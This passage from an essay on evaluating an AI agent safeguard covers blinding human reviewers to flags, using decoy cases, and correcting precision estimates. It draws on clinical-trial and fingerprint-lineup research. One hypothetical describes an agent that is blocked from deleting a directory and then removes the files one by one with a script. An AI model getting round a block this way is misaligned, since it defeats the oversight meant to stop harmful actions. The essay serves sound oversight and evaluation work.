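A much larger study found no effect. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020, known as MetaBLIND), Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues collected 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. Each meta-analysis combined blinded and non-blinded trials of the same kind of treatment. The researchers compared the results of the blinded and non-blinded trials within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences.

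The analysis covered 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses for subjective results judged by an assessor. The average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), so trials with non-blinded assessors reported about the same benefits as the others. If assessors' knowledge biased the results, we would expect the ratio to fall as the judgments became more subjective. Instead, it was 0.94 for the least subjective results and 1.10 for the most subjective, with wide intervals. The researchers wrote that they had not expected this.

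The two designs can disagree because trials differ in more than blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that less tightly controlled trials, which admit a wider range of patients, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. Suppose a treatment's true odds ratio is 0.60 in tightly controlled, blinded trials and 0.75 in looser, non-blinded ones. If non-blinded assessors exaggerate the benefit by 20%, the looser trials will also report 0.60, and comparing the two groups of trials will show no difference despite the bias.

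Errors in classifying trials would also hide a bias, because they make the "blinded" and "non-blinded" groups more alike. Many published trials don't explain who was blinded, so the MetaBLIND researchers often had to infer it from phrases such as "double blind". They wrote to the trials' authors in some unclear cases and got answers from about half. Some assessors who were supposed to be blinded may also have learned which treatment a patient had.

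The comparisons within trials have their own weaknesses. Each of the 21 trials had at least one of five problems that Hróbjartsson and colleagues had listed in advance, such as a long gap between the two assessments, or a blinded assessor who saw photographs of a wound while the non-blinded one examined the patient. Using photographs may account for part of the difference between the two assessments. Few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be unusual, perhaps because the researchers already suspected a bias.

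Chance could also explain some of the disagreement. The interval for the 43 trials extends down to an exaggeration of 8%, and the MetaBLIND interval extends up to 14%, so a bias of around 10% would be compatible with both. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, rates the certainty of the evidence on assessors as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between them. The between-trial comparisons it pooled also pointed towards exaggerated benefits.

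Results on side effects may be more relevant, because reviewers of stopped actions also judge harm. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no average difference between those with blinded and non-blinded assessors (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.07). It did find differences when the patients, or the people treating them, were not blinded. This is possibly because patients and their doctors are often the first to notice and describe a side effect, and knowing the treatment may affect what they tell a blinded assessor. The same could happen if OpenAI's triage agent read an alert and summarised the case for a reviewer who had not seen the alert. Blinding the reviewer would then achieve little, because the alert could still influence them through the summary.

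For a company deciding whether to blind its reviewers, comparisons within trials are the better guide because they hold the case constant and change what the assessor knows, as blinding a review does. Comparisons between trials cover more kinds of medicine and give good reason not to assume the bias is large everywhere. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend keeping blinding wherever feasible until someone has repeated their study.

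### Actions that give the flag away

Some actions reveal by their content that a safeguard would have stopped them. A reviewer who reads a command to erase a company's whole customer database will assume that something blocked it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which blinding had clearly failed in a similar way, for example because ceramic material visible on an X-ray showed which treatment the patient had received.

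For a command as dangerous as that, the leak matters little, because the reviewer would put the probability of harm near 100% even without a flag. It matters more for cases like `exports_old`. If reviewers know that the safeguard blocks any deletion of a directory the user did not name, they can work out from the request and the listing that the safeguard flagged this deletion. The flag may influence them almost as much as if they had seen it. The company can't hide the request, because reviewers need it to judge the case. It could choose reviewers who don't know the safeguard's rules, though they may also know less about the systems.

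Removing too much can also mislead reviewers. Suppose the safeguard blocked the deletion of `exports_old`, and ten minutes later the agent wrote a script that removed the files one at a time. The script is alarming because of the earlier block. If the company removes every trace of the safeguard, the reviewer sees a routine cleanup script and rates it accordingly. The person preparing the file could mention the block but hide its source by writing "an approver refused this deletion at 14:10", since the approver could be a colleague or a classifier. The flag on the script itself would stay hidden.

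Less context also means more random error in the estimates. This is often acceptable, since the company mostly needs averages over many cases. It isn't acceptable if the missing context hides the same kind of danger each time, as it would if every file omitted earlier refusals.

Dropping cases that reviewers can't judge causes a similar problem. Suppose reviewers can't judge 100 of the 650 illustrative files, and 60 of those are harmful. These might be uploads whose danger depends on a conversation that the company removed. The remaining 550 files contain 100 harmful actions, so the measured precision falls from 24.6% to 18%. The company should report how many cases reviewers could not judge, and have someone judge a sample of them with the full context.

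### Checking whether reviewers guessed

Kahan and colleagues note that researchers rarely test or report whether blinding held. A company can test it by asking reviewers, after they have locked their estimate, to guess whether the safeguard flagged the action, how sure they are and what made them think so. Asking earlier would draw their attention to flags. If reviewers are asked after every file, they will expect the question from the second file onwards, so it is better to ask at the end of a session or only about a few randomly chosen cases.

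If the review set contains flagged and unflagged actions, the company can compare how often reviewers guess "flagged" for each kind. Reviewers who guess "flagged" for 60% of both kinds can't tell them apart, even though they are right about 60% of the flagged ones. With 100 independent guesses about each kind, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between the two rates.

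A large gap can arise even if the files don't leak the flag, because reviewers may guess "flagged" when they see that an action is harmful. Suppose the set contains the 650 flagged actions and 650 randomly chosen unflagged ones. About 160 of the flagged actions and 3 of the unflagged ones are harmful. A reviewer who recognises every harmful action and guesses "flagged" only for those would do so for 25% of the flagged actions and less than 1% of the unflagged ones.

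The company can look for leaks by comparing only actions that the reviewers rated as almost certainly harmless. A large gap among these would suggest that something other than danger revealed the flag, and the reviewers' explanations may help identify it. For example, reviewers may have noticed that logs of blocked actions end abruptly, while other logs include the command's output. Ending every log at the command would fix this. A small gap could remain even without a leak, because safeguards tend to flag actions that look suspicious, including harmless ones.

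Guesses no better than chance do not prove that blinding worked. At the end of Weber and colleagues' experiment, participants could say which of the three groups they thought they had been in. A little over a third of the students were correct, which is about what random guessing would give, and just over half of the professionals were. Yet the groups had read different texts, one of which explicitly told readers to ignore the later offence. People can evidently fail to identify a condition that was spelled out for them, and information they can't report may still have influenced their judgment.

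Imperfect blinding also makes flag-induced bias look smaller than it is. Suppose seeing a flag raises estimates by ten points, and 40% of the reviewers who don't see it guess that the action was flagged and react just as strongly. The two groups will then differ by only six points. A company should report the results of the guessing test beside the measured gap, so that readers don't mistake it for the full effect.

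For `exports_old`, the company would ask the reviewer to guess whether the action was flagged. It would ask after the 15% estimate and before revealing the billing program. A reviewer who answers "flagged, because nobody would send me this otherwise" is guessing from the fact that they were asked to review it, so better redaction of the file won't help. If the company sends reviewers only stopped actions, that guess is always right.

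## Decoys: mixing unflagged cases into the review

Redacting a file can't hide the flag from reviewers who receive only stopped actions. Forensic examiners face the same problem because they usually compare a crime-scene fingerprint with only the suspect's. Yuen (2024), in *Face Matching Lineups*, points out that hiding the rest of the case from examiners can't remove the assumption that the suspect is probably the culprit, because a comparison with one person reveals who the suspect is.

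Decoys weaken this assumption. If the company mixes 650 unflagged actions with the 650 flagged ones from the illustrative figures, a reviewer who can't tell them apart knows only that each file has an even chance of having been flagged. Any remaining suspicion applies equally to both groups, so it can't make the flagged actions look worse than the others.

### Three kinds of added case

The simplest decoys are ordinary unflagged actions by the same agents in the same period. They hide which actions were flagged, and they give the company some information about what the safeguard misses. That information is weak, because a random sample of 650 unflagged actions would contain only about three harmful ones. Reviewers who wrongly call 10% of harmless actions harmful would mark about 65 of the others, and the company could not tell the three from the 65 without investigating all of them.

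Random unflagged actions also make poor decoys. Coding agents mostly read files and run tests, so a reviewer would soon guess that the deletions and uploads are the flagged actions. The company can use unflagged deletions and uploads as decoys instead. If its safeguard produces a risk score, the company can choose actions that scored just below the threshold, much as TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared Wikipedia edits just above and below a threshold. This sample no longer represents all unflagged actions, so the company needs a separate random sample to estimate what the safeguard misses.

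The company can measure how often reviewers see danger where there is none by giving them decoys it knows to be harmless. Unflagged actions are an easy source of these because they ran, so the company can check what happened. If an agent deleted a directory three months ago and the company has confirmed that no program needed it, the company can end the log at the command and give it to a reviewer, who will face the same uncertainty as with `exports_old`.

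Decoys known to be harmful show how often reviewers recognise real danger. They can come from past incidents, from staged tasks, or from running a stopped command on a copy of the server and finding that it would have destroyed live data. Harmful decoys are scarcer than harmless ones. Reviewers may also remember a past incident, and a staged attack may be easier to recognise than a real mistake.

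The best source of known cases of either sort is probably stopped actions that somebody has already investigated thoroughly. Once an engineer has opened `exports_old` and tested the backup, the company knows what the deletion would have done, and it can give the original evidence to a reviewer who has never heard of the case. These cases resemble the ones the company wants judged because the same safeguard flagged them.

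### Fingerprints hidden among fillers

Nobody appears to have tested decoys on reviewers of agents' actions. The closest tested method is the evidence lineup, also known as the filler-control method. The examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's print and several fillers, which are prints from people who could not have left the one at the crime scene. The examiner doesn't know which print is the suspect's, so a rumour that the suspect confessed can't make that print look like a better match.

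Quigley-McBride and Wells presented the first test of this idea on fingerprints in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination* (2017) and published it in full in 2018. Their participants were novices. According to Yuen, lineups reduced false matches and slightly reduced correct ones. But participants did not get better at saying that no print matched, and many of their false matches were to fillers instead of the innocent suspect.

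*Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (2020) repeated and extended the experiment, again with novices. To save time and staff, its second experiment used lineups only at the verification stage, when another examiner checks the first one's conclusion. In both experiments, lineups reduced the effect of suggestive information and protected innocent suspects from false matches.

The drawbacks are clearer in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025). Its participants were 347 undergraduates and, in a second experiment, 105 forensic science students, nearly half of whom had no fingerprint training. After a short training video, each person judged eight crime-scene prints. Some compared each print with the suspect's print alone, and others with a lineup of the suspect's print and three similar-looking fillers. The suspect's print matched in half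 of the cases.

| Participants and case | Matched the suspect, single print | Matched the suspect, lineup |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Undergraduates, guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Forensic students, innocent suspect | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Forensic students, guilty suspect | 66.5% | 44.9% |

A match on the suspect's print was stronger evidence when it came from a lineup. Among undergraduates, a match on the suspect was 1.9 times as common for guilty suspects as for innocent ones with a single print, and 2.9 times as common with a lineup. But lineups led participants to miss a large share of the correct matches, and made it harder to clear anyone. When the suspect was innocent, participants correctly found no match in 64.3% of judgments on single prints, compared with 26.7% of judgments on lineups. In most of the other lineups, they picked a filler.

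Participants received no suggestive information about the suspect, so the study measured the drawbacks of fillers but not how well they block bias. It did test supporters' claim that examiners who regularly learn of their mistakes on fillers would become less overconfident. Participants in the lineup groups learned of a mistake in about half of their cases, yet their confidence in their matches exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points in both experiments. With single prints, confidence and accuracy were within about five points of each other. The researchers suspect that lineups led to more overconfidence because they were harder, since people tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks. Eight cases may also be too few to learn from.

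Only one of these tests used professionals. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* (2020), 43 experienced examiners judged either single prints or lineups. Those with lineups made fewer correct identifications and more often called the comparison inconclusive. Errors were rare, but lineups occasionally exposed one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Experts may also be less biased to begin with. *Testing Potential Contextual Bias Effects During Verification Stage* gave people another examiner's supposed conclusions before they compared prints, and the experts made 4 errors while the novices made 46.

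The loss of correct matches probably matters less for stopped actions. A lineup asks the examiner to choose among several similar prints, so the examiner can pick a filler instead of the guilty suspect's print. A reviewer judges each action separately, and can call `exports_old` dangerous whatever the next file contains. For the same reason, decoys would not draw false alarms away from harmless flagged actions. The caution of the 43 examiners may still carry over. Reviewers who know that some answers can be checked may tick "impossible to judge" more often, and the company would have to include those cases in its analysis.

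A proposal by Guyll and Madon (2023), which the 2025 study describes, comes closer to a review with decoys. A go-between gives the examiner two pairs of prints, a real pair from the case and a mock pair whose answer the go-between knows. The examiner judges each pair separately without knowing which is real. No one has tested this procedure yet.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Known cases let a company correct its measured precision as well as check its reviewers. If $\pi$ is the safeguard's true precision, $d$ is the share of harmful actions that reviewers call harmful and $a$ is the share of harmless actions that they call harmful, then the share of all flagged actions that they call harmful is

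$$q = \pi d + (1 - \pi)\,a .$$

Solving for the precision gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - a}{d - a} .$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction, which they call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If reviewers call 30% of the flagged actions harmful, along with 10% of the known-harmless decoys and 90% of the known-harmful ones, the corrected precision is

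$$\frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 25\% .$$

Without the correction, the company would overstate its count of prevented harms by a fifth. The same formula works for reviewers who give probabilities, if their average estimates replace the shares. The formula corrects only the total and doesn't show which flagged actions the reviewers got wrong.

The corrected figure is less precise than the raw one because the company has to estimate the error rates too. With 650 flagged actions and no decoys, the 95% interval would be about 3.5 percentage points either side of 30%, which is the wrong answer. With 150 known-harmless and 50 known-harmful decoys, it would be about 7 points either side of the corrected figure, 25%. More of the decoys should be harmless here because most flagged actions are harmless, so an error in $a$ affects the result more than an error in $d$.

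The correction also needs reviewers who can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. If they called 50% of the harmful decoys and 30% of the harmless ones harmful, the company would divide by 0.2, and any error in $q$ would be five times as large in the result. Chance can produce a negative estimate of precision, for instance if $q$ is 8% and $a$ is 10%. In that case the company can conclude only that few of the flags were right.

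The most important assumption is that reviewers make mistakes on decoys as often as on real cases. Decoys are likely to be too easy. If the harmless decoys are routine cleanups, reviewers might call only 1% of them harmful while still misjudging 10% of the harmless flagged actions. The formula would then put the share of flagged actions that are harmful at 33% when the true share is 25%. Harmful decoys that are too obvious make the estimate too low. If reviewers recognise 99% of them but only 70% of the real dangers, the formula will give 17% instead of 25%.

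Using stopped actions that somebody has investigated reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because error rates on deletions, which are easy to check, may not apply to uploads. The company should calculate a separate error rate for each kind of action, and say that it has none for the kinds it can never check.

A visible flag breaks the assumption if it appears only on the real cases. In an earlier example, reviewers recognised all 160 harmful actions but, influenced by the flag, also called 98 of the 490 harmless ones harmful, which raised measured precision from 24.6% to 39.7%. Decoys without flags would not reveal this error. If the decoys were stopped actions with their flags attached, reviewers would presumably call 20% of the harmless ones harmful too, and the correction would give (0.397 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 24.6%. A company that can't hide the flag from its reviewers can therefore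 correct for its effect if the known cases also carry flags.

### Showing the flag at random

The correction doesn't show how much of the reviewers' error comes from the flag. Measuring that requires the comparison described earlier, in which reviewers are randomly assigned to see the flag or not.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) used this kind of random assignment. In one task, 149 people recruited online compared a photo of an armed robber with three faces that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. The experimenters randomly assigned each face a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated each face's similarity to the robber's from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.21 for the face with a score of 98, 3.58 for 90 and 3.20 for 84. The researchers had picked photos of people who only looked like the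 robber, but 110 of the 149 participants identified one of them as the robber.

The participants were amateurs, and 128 of them made at least two errors on a simple attention check. Professionals can be swayed too. Software that searches fingerprint databases returns a ranked list of candidates, and in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim set out to measure how such output affects examiners. In a 2012 experiment described in the facial recognition study, Dror and colleagues shuffled the lists before examiners saw them. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Some examiners now want laboratories to remove the scores and shuffle the lists in ordinary casework.

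For stopped actions, the company could ask ten reviewers to judge independently of any flag, then give them all the same 44 flagged actions. The review software would show the flag on a random half of each reviewer's files. On the other half it would display "flag status not shown", so that reviewers don't take a missing flag to mean the action was unflagged. Every action would get five judgments with the flag and five without. Because the same people judge the same actions under both conditions, differences in how strict the reviewers are largely cancel out.

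If reviewers called the actions harmful in 48% of judgments with the flag and 35% without it, the flag's effect would be 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 22. This design provides about 220 judgments per version, enough to detect an effect of that size 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 5-point effect equally reliably would take nearly 1,500 judgments per version. Ten reviewers are also few to generalise from, since flags may sway some people much more than others. A company with a larger team should use more reviewers and give each fewer files.

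A simpler design would show every flag to half of the reviewers and none to the others, which avoids drawing the second group's attention to flags. But if one group happens to be stricter, the difference will look like an effect of the flag. If each reviewer read 22 files, even a small tendency to be strict or lenient (a correlation of 0.05 between one reviewer's judgments) would roughly double the number of judgments required.

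The 13-point gap doesn't show which set of judgments is closer to the truth. In one company, a quarter of the flagged actions might be harmful. Without the flag, reviewers call 95% of the harmful actions and 15% of the harmless ones harmful, or 35% overall. With the flag, they call 96% and 32% harmful, or 48% overall, so nearly all of the increase is false alarms. In another company, half of the flagged actions might be harmful, and reviewers call 10% of the harmless ones harmful with or without the flag. The flag raises the share of harmful actions they recognise from 60% to 86%, which also moves the total from 35% to 48%, but here the whole increase is correct. The flag influenced both groups, but the second company should probably give its reviewers better evidence, because without the flag they missed two in five harmful actions.

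Only known cases can distinguish these situations, so the company should include some among the actions whose flags it randomly shows or hides.

### When decoys make harm rarer

Adding unflagged actions makes harmful cases rarer in the review. Of the 650 flagged actions, 24.6% are harmful. Mixing in 650 unflagged actions lowers that share to 12.5%, and mixing in 1,950 lowers it to 6.5%. Two lines of research suggest that this matters, but they point in opposite directions.

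The first comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar difference among radiologists. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a screening service, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

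The effect also appears in fingerprint comparison. *What does the low prevalence effect mean for forensic science?*, an interview with the forensic psychologist Bethany Growns by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, reports that people made more false matches when true matches were common, and that trained and novice participants showed the same pattern. Reviewers who see mostly dangerous actions may likewise judge too many harmless ones to be harmful. Adding decoys makes dangerous actions a smaller share of the cases, which could reduce false alarms but cause more misses.

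The other line of research found that people widen a category as its members become rarer. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning them, or paying them to resist the change, didn't prevent it. Similar shifts occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. A reviewer who sees few dangerous actions might likewise start to call mildly careless ones dangerous.

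*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for the conflict. People who were told after each answer whether it was right became more reluctant to report rare targets, while people who got no feedback widened the category. Reviewers of stopped actions rarely learn whether they were right, so they seem more likely to widen it too. That is uncertain, because judging colours and shapes is very different from reading server logs, and searching a long log for one dangerous detail is somewhat like searching a mammogram. Still, the study suggests that a company should be careful about telling reviewers how they did on decoys. The feedback might not cure overconfidence, judging by the fingerprint students, and it might make reviewers miss more real dangers.

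Either shift would change the raw share of actions that reviewers call harmful. But if the company scatters its known cases evenly among the real ones, the shift should affect known and real cases alike, and the correction would largely account for it. Testing reviewers in a separate session would not work as well. In the mammography study, the 12% miss rate from the special session would have been badly wrong for daily work. Suppose reviewers recognise 88% of harmful actions in a test where half of the cases are harmful, but only 70% in the real queue, and call 10% of harmless actions harmful in both. If the true precision is 25%, the company would calculate 19% using the rates from the test.

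The company could also add harmful decoys so that dangerous actions are as common in the review as they were before. In the set of 1,300 actions, returning the share to 24.6% would take about 208 harmful decoys, more than most companies could find or convincingly stage. Keeping the mix constant from month to month is easier, and it at least prevents a change in the number of decoys from looking like a change in the safeguard.

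### Recognisable decoys and extra work

A reviewer who recognises a decoy may judge it more carefully than a real case, and the measured error rates will then be too low. Fingerprint research suggests how hard it is to make convincing decoys for experts. For *Examining the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Fingerprint Lineups using Fingerprint Matching Techniques*, Huang wrote software to pick similar-looking fillers from a public database of about 1,900 prints. An expert who tried the resulting lineups had to examine each print carefully, but Huang still found it difficult to make lineups that would challenge an examiner and concluded that this would take a very large database.

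Companies have an advantage over forensic laboratories because they can choose decoys from the thousands of real actions their agents produce. Invented cases are easier to spot. A staged deletion may have a tidy user request, file dates that all fall in the same week, or a server name that no colleague recognizes. Real logs from other teams, cut off at the same point as the flagged ones, avoid most of these signs. The guessing test for flags also works for decoys, and if reviewers identify them much more often than chance, the correction isn't safe to use.

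Reviewers can know that decoys exist without knowing which files they are, so the company doesn't need to deceive them. Somebody outside the review team needs to hold the list of decoys, because otherwise a reviewer who mistakes a staged attack for a real one could shut down an agent or wake the security team.

The remaining drawback is the extra time that decoys take to review. At ten minutes a file, reviewing the 650 flagged actions takes about 108 hours. Adding 650 unflagged actions and 200 known cases raises that to 250 hours, not counting the investigations needed to establish the answers to the known cases. Huang names limited time, money and staff as the main obstacle to evidence lineups, and many forensic laboratories already have backlogs.

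A company that only wants to estimate precision doesn't have to review every flagged action. Reviewing a random 200 of them, mixed with 200 unflagged actions and 200 known cases, would take 100 hours, slightly less than reviewing all the flagged actions without decoys. The estimate would be accurate to within about 9 or 10 percentage points, which is too rough to detect a small change in the safeguard but could distinguish a precision of 25% from one of 40%. The company could run this review twice a year and handle its everyday alerts without decoys, much as the 2020 fingerprint experiment reserved lineups for the verification stage.
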